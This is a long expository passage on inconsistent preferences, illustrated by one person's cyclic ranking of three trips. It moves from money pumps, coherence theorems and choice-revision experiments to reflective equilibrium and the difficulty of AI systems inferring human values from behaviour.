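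We can apply the same idea to Mira's cycle. Suppose she also ranks all three trips above staying at home. We keep transitivity as a rule of inference, and add the rule that preferring x to y implies not preferring y to x. Her preferences for A over B and B over C imply that she prefers A to C, but her preference for C over A implies that she doesn't. The same reasoning gives a contradiction about every pair of trips. But we can't derive that she prefers staying at home to any of them, so the contradictions involve only the three trips.

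This structure records more of what she wants than the others do, including the conflict. It is also the least useful for choosing a trip, because it supports every comparison among the three trips in both directions. A friend who used it would know not to leave her at home, but he would need some other reason to pick the Alps, the beach or the city.

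## Do general principles settle particular preferences?

Mira's friend might choose between the Alps, the beach and the city for her by turning to the general principles she accepts. She may think that her preferences should be consistent, that she shouldn't spend more than she can afford, or that friends who travel together should take turns choosing. A principle might give him a reason to pick one trip when her choices don't.

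### The money pump

The usual argument for consistency doesn't depend on which trips Mira likes. Suppose she has a ticket for the beach (B) and would pay $1 to swap any trip for one she prefers. A trader offers her the Alps (A) for her beach ticket and $1, then the city (C) for the Alps ticket and $1, and finally the beach for the city ticket and $1. She accepts each time, so she ends up with the ticket she started with and $3 less.

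She can stop the loss by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Her new ordering | What she does when she meets the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Alps over beach | B-C-A | keeps the beach and pays nothing |
| city over Alps | A-B-C | pays $1 and stops at the Alps |
| beach over city | C-A-B | pays $2 and stops at the city |

These are the three orderings that tied as nearest to her choices from pairs, and the money pump doesn't break the tie. She pays the least under B-C-A only because she started with the beach. If she had started with the Alps, she would have paid nothing under A-B-C and $2 under B-C-A.

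Dropping her preference for the city over the Alps may not be enough. If she has no preference between them, she might still accept a free swap. She would then pay $1 for the Alps, take the city for free and pay $1 to return to the beach. To be safe, she has to prefer the Alps to the city or refuse the free swap.

### Are there theorems behind the argument?

Writers who use money pumps often cite "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that anyone whose choices don't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves her worse off in some respect she cares about, and better off in none, than another strategy she could have followed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. He goes through the results that people usually cite:

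- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, and neither does a similar theorem of Savage's, in which a person's preferences also determine her probabilities.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They put no limits on her preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to people whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

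Money pumps show how people can lose money, but they rest on assumptions about how people trade. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the person can compare every pair of options. People who can't do this can protect themselves by refusing anything they rank below an option they have already turned down.

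Thornley argues that this policy never makes a person act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive where she has them and she can foresee the trades. Suppose she gives up the Alps to choose later between two other trips, and the policy rules out one of them for being worse than the Alps. This would go against her preferences only if the remaining trip were even worse. But then both trips would be worse than the Alps, and she would have foreseen this and kept the Alps.

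The policy has a bigger drawback for Mira because her preferences form a cycle. After she swaps the beach for the Alps, the policy stops her from taking the city, which she ranks below the beach. That ends the money pump, but she has to act against her preference for the city over the Alps.

Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose Mira has a fixed price for every swap, which is negative if someone would have to pay her to make it, and no series of swaps can return her to her original trip with less money. If she would pay to go from the beach to the Alps, and from the Alps to the city, she must demand payment to go from the city to the beach. Otherwise the trader could profit by taking her through all three swaps.

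Thornley accepts that this is a theorem, but points out that it rules out only cycles. Shah gives Mira a price for every swap, which assumes that she can compare every pair of trips. Shah answers that all theorems have assumptions, and that a plain-English summary will usually leave some out. They end up largely agreeing about the mathematics. Thornley's objection matters a great deal for someone who can't compare her options, but much less for Mira, because her case is a cycle, which Shah's theorem does rule out.

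### Is losing money a reason to change?

Grace doubts that the loss gives an incoherent person a reason to reform. Mira paid each time to get a trip she preferred. If she counts the $3 as a loss, why shouldn't she also count the three improvements as gains?

Grace gives the example of someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person is willing to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, so by their own valuations, having $1 less is no worse. By repeating these trades, or making them in reverse, they can reach any amount of money without making a swap they mind. If they value bread and everything else in money, their valuations of those things become inconsistent too. They can then say that it would be better to become coherent, but they can equally say that it would be better to become less coherent. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people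 don't seem indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time, but she would like an explanation of why they do.

A defender can reply that Mira can see she has lost without working anything out, because she would rather have the beach and $3 than the beach alone. Grace could still ask why this preference should count for more than the three that led Mira to pay.

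In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests a test that avoids weighing one preference against another. Take any sequence of decisions and list everything the person could end up with. Her choices are rational if, in every sequence, they lead only to outcomes she would have been willing to pick from the whole list. In symbols,

C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*),

where T is the sequence, T\* is the list of possible outcomes, C\*(T) contains the outcomes her choices might lead to, and C(T\*) contains those she would accept from the list. If she fails the test, we can show her a sequence in which her own choices keep her from getting what she wants.

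People can have cyclic preferences without ending up with an outcome they would have rejected from the full set of options. Suppose a man would accept one volt of electric shock for $2, and a second volt for another $2, but would refuse two volts for $4 if the only alternative were no shock and no money. His preferences form a cycle, but if he would willingly take any of the three outcomes when offered them all together, he can't end up with one he would have rejected in that choice. Ahmed thinks such a person can dismiss objections to where his choices have led him.

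Mira fails the test when the travel agent offers her the beach first and the other two trips only if she declines. She ends up with the beach or the city, although the Alps are the only trip she picks when she sees all three. She therefore has a reason of her own to change something, but more than one change would work. She could start choosing the Alps over the city, or she could become willing to take either the Alps or the city from the full menu. With the second change, she would pass the test and still have her cycle.

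### Do people change their choices to fit their principles?

Even if no argument for consistency can pick an ordering for Mira, she may know which choice she would change once she sees the conflict. Leonard Savage changed one of his own choices this way. In 1952, Maurice Allais presented him with the pair of choices now known as the Allais paradox, and Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, his own version of independence. He then considered only the cases in which the options differed, and asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed prize for a ten-in-eleven chance of one five times as large. He decided that he wouldn't, and reversed his second choice. The principle implied only that one of his answers had to change, and he needed a fresh judgement about the gamble to know which.

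In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They asked 29 people to make Allais's two choices, showed each an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Those who had violated Savage's principle read his argument, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's. In the second round, 17 of the 29 still chose as Allais expected. In a further experiment, other participants rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then choose as Savage recommended.

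Slovic and Tversky had few participants, and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people violated the principle, and 32 of them changed their choices to satisfy it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had satisfied it violated it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violations rose from 60 to 61.

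*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this approach with one that introduces the principles in abstract terms before people make any choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used the abstract approach with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They showed participants six rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and asked whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them. For example, if a participant accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. If she had rejected the rule, she would make that last choice herself.

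The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which had led people to violate the rules in earlier experiments. Whenever someone broke a rule she had accepted, the experimenters showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Her payment could depend on either her original or her revised answers, so she had a reason to take both seriously.

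| Rule | Accepted the rule | Broke it after accepting it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency condition | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer better chances of better prizes | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | about 85% | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

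The last three columns give shares of the 468 violations. In the few remaining cases, participants usually changed a choice but were still inconsistent.

People who wanted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for people who had preferred to choose for themselves. This makes it more plausible that many violations are mistakes, since people can break a rule without noticing even when they want to follow it. Fatigue may explain why participants left some conflicts unresolved. They left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance.

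Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that participants might accept any rule an experimenter offered, so they also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who has chosen A over B and B over C to choose C over A. The laboratory participants weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Only 11% of them accepted the opposite rules. When participants broke an opposite rule they had accepted, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%.

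A follow-up with 500 people online is less reassuring. Although 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite, they treated violations of the two rules almost identically. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases for both. They dropped the rule in 24% of cases for independence and 22% for its opposite. For independence, then, a revised choice may show only that someone wanted their answers to be consistent. The laboratory results for transitivity and the consistency condition are much stronger, although those for transitivity come from only 41 violations.

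Even someone who accepts transitivity has to decide which choices to hold fixed. Mira chose the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, and the city over the Alps. If we keep her first two choices, transitivity requires the Alps over the city. If we keep the last two, it requires the beach over the Alps. The screen in the experiment showed the choice that followed from the rule, which may have drawn attention to one way of removing the conflict. But participants could change any of their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck count every change that removed the conflict as a success for the rule. Their results suggest that Mira would want to repair her cycle, but we can't tell from them how she would do it.

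### Fairness and prudence

A principle with more content than consistency can determine which option Mira should rank first. Suppose she believes that she shouldn't fly when she could take a train, and that she can reach only the city by train. She should then rank the city first. If she keeps her preference for the Alps over the beach, her ordering is C-A-B.

Few of the principles people live by are this precise. Mira may agree that she should not spend more on a holiday than she can comfortably afford. That principle rules out a trip that would use up her savings and allows one that costs a day's pay, but it leaves open whether two weeks' pay is too much. She could set a limit of $1,000, but then she needs a reason for choosing $1,000 over $1,100.

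Principles can also be unclear about what they require. Suppose Mira shares a $900 apartment with a friend who earns twice as much as she does, and they agree to split the cost fairly. If fairness means equal shares, they pay $450 each. If it means shares in proportion to income, she pays $300 and her friend pays $600. Both can sincerely accept the principle of fairness and still disagree about what each should pay.

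Sometimes two principles conflict. For example, it may be the friend's turn to choose, and he may choose a trip that Mira can't comfortably afford. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, with no fixed ranking among them. In his view, when duties conflict, we have to judge which matters more in that case. If Ross is right, Mira can't get the answer from her principles alone, because she needs a judgement about the particular case to apply them.

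In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a 1950 survey in which the order of two questions changed people's answers. When interviewers first asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% supported the communist ones. Armstrong suggests that most people were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question brought one of these to mind more strongly than the other.

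The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that we deal with conflicts by making our principles more specific. Mira could replace "friends should take turns choosing" with "friends should take turns choosing among trips that both can afford". People often do this, and the new principle can guide later decisions. But people can also tailor a principle to whatever they already want. If Mira adds an exception for every trip she dislikes, her principle will fit all her choices but won't help predict or correct any of them. The same problem arises when we describe the options so finely that nobody can be inconsistent. Armstrong makes a related point about moral frameworks, to which people can add so many exceptions that only the names stay the same.

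Mira could avoid all this with a rule such as "always take the cheapest trip", which settles every choice unless two prices are equal. But she would probably abandon the rule the first time the cheapest trip was to a place she hated, which would mean she trusts some of her particular preferences more than the rule.

### Reflective equilibrium

If principles and preferences can correct each other, we need a way to decide which to revise. Nelson Goodman described a method for this in the 1950s, writing about logic. We justify particular inferences by showing that they follow our rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and called the state in which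 principles and judgements agree "reflective equilibrium".

Suppose Mira accepts the principle about trains but prefers the beach to the city. She could give up the preference, give up the principle, or allow herself one flight a year. She then checks the result against her other judgements, such as what she thinks of friends who fly, and keeps making changes until nothing conflicts. If she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, philosophers call the result wide reflective equilibrium.

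The difficulty is that she may be able to reach several different equilibria, and the order in which she thinks about things may determine which one she reaches. Suppose she accepts transitivity and goes through her three preferences one at a time, keeping each unless it conflicts with those she has already kept. The first two never conflict, so she always rejects the last:

- If she considers the city over the Alps last, she ends up with A-B-C.
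- If she considers the Alps over the beach last, she ends up with B-C-A.
- If she considers the beach over the city last, she ends up with C-A-B.

Each result is stable. For instance, once she has settled on A-B-C, her old preference for the city over the Alps conflicts with the two preferences she kept, so she has no reason to return to it.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of a series of moral dilemmas affected even professional philosophers' verdicts, as well as the general principles they later endorsed. Armstrong observes that when philosophers see that their principles imply a conclusion they dislike, they usually agree about the logic but not about which belief to give up. He suspects that chance influences which views they end up with, so he would rather study how they change their minds than assume that the process leads to one final answer.

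Mira can make the order irrelevant if she always gives up her weakest preference. In the earlier example, she would pay only $10 to swap the Alps for the city but $40 for each of the other swaps, so she gives up the $10 preference no matter when she considers it, and reaches A-B-C. But this assumes that what she would pay measures how much a preference should count, and arbitrary numbers can influence what people will pay.

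She could instead accept only the conclusions she would reach in every order. This is safer, but she wouldn't rank any pair of trips the same way in all three orders, so she would learn nothing about where to go.

### Wanting to be consistent

Armstrong treats consistency as a matter of people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. He gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes time taking taxis in a circle. But someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose travels in the same circle for good reasons. Redescribing a person's preferences can remove almost any apparent conflict, so he thinks we should look at her meta-preferences to see which descriptions she would accept.

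Suppose a woman wants a certain amount of company each week, so she sometimes looks for people and sometimes avoids them. We could interpret this in several ways:

| Interpretation | What we would do | Danger if we always do this |
|---|---|---|
| One of her two desires is a mistake | keep only the desire for company or only the desire to be alone | she has hardly any preferences left |
| She really does want a moderate amount of company | leave her preference as it is | every bad mood and quirk becomes a true preference |
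| She wants to feel connected, and company is a means to that | look for the best way to make her feel connected | we might replace her friends with a drug |

Her meta-preferences can help us choose. Armstrong's favourite film depends on his mood. He doesn't want his moods to stop changing, but he would like more control over the changes and might eliminate some of the worst ones. If Mira feels the same way about her moods, we shouldn't force all her choices into one ordering, though we might ignore a choice she made in a mood she wishes she never had. If she is embarrassed by her cycle and wants to remove it, she has a reason to become consistent even if no trader ever exploits her.

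This works only if her meta-preferences are clear and deserve more weight than the preferences they are about. Armstrong expects most people's meta-preferences to be even more open to random influence than their ordinary opinions, because people have hardly thought about them. Mira's meta-preferences may also conflict. She might want to be consistent but also spontaneous, and enjoy booking the city on a whim. A commenter on his work pointed out that people who value play and freedom may value doing things that look irrational. Armstrong agreed, and said that overly elegant systems lose such values.

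### Asking about cases she hasn't considered

At any moment, most of a person's preferences aren't on her mind. Someone choosing a hotel isn't thinking about press freedom, but could give an opinion if a friend asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes to identify these preferences by the judgements she would make if something such as a question or an email briefly brought the subject to her attention.

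He represents each judgement as a comparison between two imagined situations, with a number whose sign shows which one she prefers and whose size shows how strongly. He then considers every short prompt that someone could give her over a period such as a week. Each prompt has to be the first she receives in that period, so that she answers before other questions can change her. Nobody could run all these versions of the same week, so we would have to estimate her answers.

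A one-step hypothetical goes slightly further, because it is a question about something new to her. One of Armstrong's examples is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He wants to know what she would think about such a problem now, without first making her wiser or better informed.

This method uses only people's answers to the first question they are asked, so it avoids one source of order dependence in reflective equilibrium. But it can also leave out the effect of general principles on those answers. In the press survey, 36% said yes for communist journalists when that question came first, and 90% said yes for American journalists when that one did. The gap almost disappears in the second answers, 73% and 66%, probably because people who had just answered one question felt they should treat the other side the same way. We record a double standard if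 we count only first answers, but counting second answers too lets the earlier question influence the result.

Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another, more often when the questions are unfamiliar. A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, and that the pattern of contradictions is informative. For example, if Mira chooses the city only when a question mentions museums, we learn that culture matters to her. But we would still have to decide how much weight to give that question.

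### What would a wiser Mira want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, went much further in 2004. He asked what a very powerful AI should aim for, given that people's present wishes are often confused or mistaken. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

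The idea is easiest to accept when someone lacks a simple fact. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but we know the diamond is in box B, so we give him what he wants by giving him box B. If Mira chose the city over the Alps only because she wrongly believed there was no snow, we could likewise correct her belief and expect A-B-C.

But her conflict may not come from a false belief. Like Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner with his cake, a wiser Mira could still be swayed by the situation and want the city more when the beach isn't available. She might also become wiser in different ways, and settle on one ordering if she thinks about rest first and another if she thinks about culture first. Yudkowsky recognises both problems. He calls it "spread" when we can't tell how a person's wishes would develop, and "muddle" when her wishes would conflict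 with each other. The three nearest orderings don't all agree about any pair of Mira's trips, so if all three are possible results, the proposal gives her friend no answer.

We also need to know what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to guide the extrapolation, which prevents someone else from imposing an ideal on them. But if Mira wants to become both more disciplined and more spontaneous, we have to decide which wish to develop first.

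Her friend could therefore use any of these approaches to choose between the Alps and the city, but only if he adds something that Mira's choices don't supply:

| Approach | When it favours one trip over the other | What he has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | if he knows which two preferences to keep | those two are more reliable than the third |
| A principle about trains | it favours the city | the principle outweighs her preference for the beach over the city |
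| Reflective equilibrium | if one preference is clearly the weakest, or every order of reflection gives the same result | the strength she reports is reliable, or agreement between the results shows what she wants |
| Meta-preferences | if she disowns one of the conflicting choices | what she wants for her preferences has authority over them |
| One-step hypotheticals | if her first answers mostly agree | brief first reactions express her values, and he has weighted the questions properly |
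| Extrapolated volition | if all the wiser versions of her agree | they count as improvements, and their wishes should guide her now |

He might ask Mira which assumption she accepts. That would respect her judgement, but her answer would be another preference, and it too could depend on when and how he asked. Armstrong illustrates the problem by asking whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He responds by asking whether they want it to, and notes that they will probably decide that while sober. He concludes that nobody can make human values fully precise without making further value judgements. Anyone who tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour needs assumptions of the same kind.

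## Can a learner recover preferences from behaviour alone?

A program that recommends holidays often can't ask people what they want and has only records of what they looked at and booked. It can learn from these to offer people more of what they already choose. If its designers want it to choose better than its users do, they need a way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make when choosing.

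### From behaviour to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The machine then searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and works back to the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this, both from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The method could help model how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine a reward function for acting successfully in some domain.

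A machine could copy a person's policy instead of inferring a reward function, but a reward function is often shorter and useful in more situations. Suppose a driver goes the long way round a school every morning, which adds four minutes to her trip. A machine that copies her can drive only the routes she has driven. If it infers that she would give up at least four minutes to avoid passing a school, it can also plan a route through a town she has never visited.

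This inference assumes that the driver took the long way on purpose. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Many later ones assume that people are noisily rational, which means they can choose any option but are more likely to choose better ones:

P(x) = e^(βR(x)) / Σ e^(βR(y)),

where R(x) is the reward for option x, the sum covers every option on the menu, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one.

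For Mira, a state is a menu and an action is the trip she chooses from it. She chose the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, the city over the Alps, and the Alps when offered all three. If β is 1 and each trip has a fixed reward, these choices are most likely when the beach and the city have equal rewards and the reward for the Alps is about 0.94 higher. With these rewards, she would choose the Alps over the city 72% of the time, so her choice of the city over the Alps looks like an ordinary mistake.

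But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If Mira likes the city best but usually overlooks it, and so chooses the Alps three times out of four, this method assigns the Alps a value 1.1 higher than the city's.

### Every reward function fits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people make mistakes. The learner starts with perfect knowledge of the environment and of a person's policy π, so it can already predict everything she will do. It then has to split the policy into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

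Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. We could say that Mira wants above all to sleep at the airport, and that her planner turns this wish, like any other, into the bookings she actually makes.

They also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which we can build from any policy. Here is how each explains Mira's choice of the city over the Alps:

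| Explanation | Reward for the city | Reward for the Alps | Planner | What her friend should book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing and merely acts | 0 | 0 | takes the city whatever the rewards are | either |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | takes the option with the highest reward | city |
| She wants the opposite and always errs | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the lowest reward | Alps |

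The same recipes work for all her choices, because a reward can depend on the menu as well as the trip. In the second explanation, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she chooses from each menu, the same method that made a twitching robot count as a utility maximiser.

Behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function. Doubling all of a rational person's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what she does, but this ambiguity is harmless because her ranking stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if we watch a rational person in enough environments or know a little about her rewards. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a result showing that we can identify the rewards exactly if we know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. We might know, say, that staying at home is always worth 0 to her.

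These remedies work only if we already know Mira's planner, the process that turns her rewards into choices. If the planner could be anything, watching her in more places doesn't help, because her choices might not depend on her rewards in any of them.

A wrong guess about her preferences can lead to a large loss. Suppose her friend has to book the Alps or the city, and knows only that her reward for each is between −1 and 1. Whichever he books, she might value it at −1 and the other at 1, so she could lose 2, the maximum possible. If he tosses a coin, her average loss is at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

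### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One might hope that a planner that ignores what Mira wants would need a longer program than a sensible account of her tastes and mistakes.

Favouring simpler pairs of planner and reward function doesn't rule out the three degenerate pairs. We can recover a person's policy from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than that. The first consists of a program for the policy and an instruction to ignore the rewards. The second uses the same program, with an instruction to give a reward of 1 whenever an action matches the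 policy. The third is the second with a minus sign added to both the planner and the reward function.

The minus signs are also a problem for sensible explanations. Suppose a planner p and a reward function R describe Mira perfectly, including her habit of overlooking trips at the back of the brochure. We can define a planner, −p, that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R gives the same behaviour, because the signs cancel. So for every sensible explanation, there is another of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite.

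Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we also penalise programs that take longer to run, the explanation in which Mira wants nothing still does well, since its planner never uses the rewards. If we require only the reward function to be simple, nothing is simpler than a reward of zero. If we require only the planner to be simple, always taking the highest reward is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be equally complex still allows a mix of these explanations, in which Mira wants nothing when the beach is available and, when it isn't, wants to do exactly what she does.

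Part of this argument is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their proofs to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

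Even a small difference in length can matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation ten digits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. But this doesn't reliably favour the sensible explanation, because in some languages it would be the longer of the two.

The claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it in three ways:

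- A sensible explanation has to say how strong each bias is, for example why arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.
- People's judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a long time without finding one.

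The second point suggests that we add something of our own when we interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show how much. The third is weak, because people have often taken centuries to find simple theories. Even if the conjecture is false, we would still need some other reason to reject the twin in which Mira wants the opposite.

### Normative assumptions

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

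Two such assumptions would rule out all three degenerate explanations of Mira's choices. The first is that her rewards depend on the trip and not on the menu. Since her choices form a cycle, she then can't always be taking the trip with the highest reward, or always the one with the lowest. The second is that she usually takes the better of two trips, which rules out a reward of zero for everything. With both assumptions, the ranking A-B-C fits best, as it did when we counted swaps.

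We couldn't test the second assumption against Mira's choices alone, because the explanation in which she usually takes the worse trip predicts the same choices. An economist might still call the assumption an ordinary claim about her psychology. It does look like one, and economists' models of error contain many claims of this kind.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give everyday examples of assumptions a learner could use to infer preferences. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Other assumptions are about meta-preferences, such as that moral values matter more than tastes, or that a person would want to lose her unconscious prejudices. Others concern how to extend preferences to unfamiliar situations. They think nobody could write down the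 full list, and they expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the machine does and revise them.

Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a program shows Mira misleading advertisements until she books the city. In one explanation, she is rational throughout and now wants the city. In another, she still wants the Alps, and the program has overridden her preference. Both explanations predict the same booking, but if the designers accept the first, they will think the program is serving her well.

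### Looking inside the head

One reply is that we can study more than behaviour. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes a poker player who has a strong hand, but her opponent is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and trust her cards, or she may be attracted to her opponent, trust his confidence and want him to win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

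Suppose the card player is a computer program whose code we can read. In one version, the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance of winning from the opponent's behaviour and calls if that chance is *below* a half. The code seems to show what the player wants.

But we have to assume that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and programmers can choose misleading names. Brain activity has no labels, so we would need to know what it represents before we could read preferences from it. With a human player, we could also watch her play when she knows her opponent's cards. That is sensible, but we would have to assume that she pursues the same goal in both games and makes few mistakes when the facts are clear.

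I think this reply is still stronger than the theorem suggests. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't distinguish the explanations, but we can distinguish them using the code, once we have an interpretation that also works for the rest of the program. Interpreting the code requires some assumptions, though they may be much less controversial than assumptions about what poker players want.

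### Would unlimited data be enough?

Rohin Shah defines "ambitious value learning" as learning a utility function good enough that a machine could use it to improve the world more than people could alone. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, he asks whether this is possible even in theory, so he allows unlimited computing power and data. The data could even include what people do when they are put in simulated worlds and given false memories.

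In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argues that inferring preferences from behaviour is hard even with unlimited data. He discusses a popular plan to observe what a user says and does, infer her preferences and act on them. Such data could give us a table of what Mira would do in every possible situation. A machine that followed the table would act exactly as she does, including booking the city whenever she would fail to consider the Alps. To do better, it would need a way to identify which entries are mistakes, which the table doesn't provide.

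We can't rely on bad predictions to show that our model of Mira's mistakes is wrong, as we normally would with a model of behaviour. The table itself is the best possible predictor, so if we keep improving our predictions, we end up with a perfect imitation of Mira. Christiano is therefore asking for a model that correctly explains her mistakes, which is a different requirement from predicting them.

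In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai suggested that a machine could start with a smaller question: how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps with time to think, good company and no outside pressure. It would then learn their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this also includes a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most such models, but Dai answered that his own view of how he wanted his life to go was almost certainly wrong.

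### Is there one set of values to find?

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI safety, thinks the search wrongly assumes that people have one true set of values. In *Goodhart*, he argues that people are physical systems, and that we can describe a physical system in more than one way. In one model, Mira likes the Alps best but sometimes overlooks them. In another, she likes the city best but overlooks it whenever she sees a beach. Steiner thinks several models like these might remain acceptable even if we knew the exact state of her brain, with no further fact to make one of them correct.

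Steiner would choose between models of people by asking how people want others to model them, rather than have a machine treat the models as rival theories and assign each a probability. The machine would have to learn how people want to be modelled from people too, which is circular. Steiner accepts this because the machine has to start somewhere, and he thinks we can want it to reason about us in a particular way without a deep justification.

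Steiner also wants the machine to be cautious when reasonable models of people disagree. If one model implies that Mira would adore a strange new kind of life and the others don't, a machine that assumed she had true values might gamble on the first model. Steiner thinks it no longer makes sense to talk about human preferences in such situations, so there is no hidden ideal life to find there. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want machines to invent new technologies.

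Steiner's view removes one worry about the theorem, since a learner can't miss the true reward function if there isn't one. But we still need a reason to reject the model in which Mira wants nothing and merely acts. His list of unsolved problems includes how to get a machine to model people as agents at all, and how to compare preferences between models that divide up the world differently. He says much of his view comes from Armstrong, who also thinks human preferences are underdefined. They differ mainly in method, as Steiner is less interested in building imperfect models of people with current tools.

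### Inferring biases and preferences together

If we need assumptions, perhaps modest ones are enough. In the 2010s, several researchers tried listing a few ways in which people go wrong, then inferring a person's preferences and biases at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for impatience. In their model, a person multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

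1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient she is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

One paper describes people walking through a small town to find lunch. One walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This is odd whether she wanted the café or a doughnut, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. The paper's model can explain her choice if she is "naive", meaning that she wanted the café and didn't foresee the temptation. A second walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. She could be "sophisticated", meaning that she foresaw the temptation, or she might have been heading for a noodle shop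 that she didn't know was closed.

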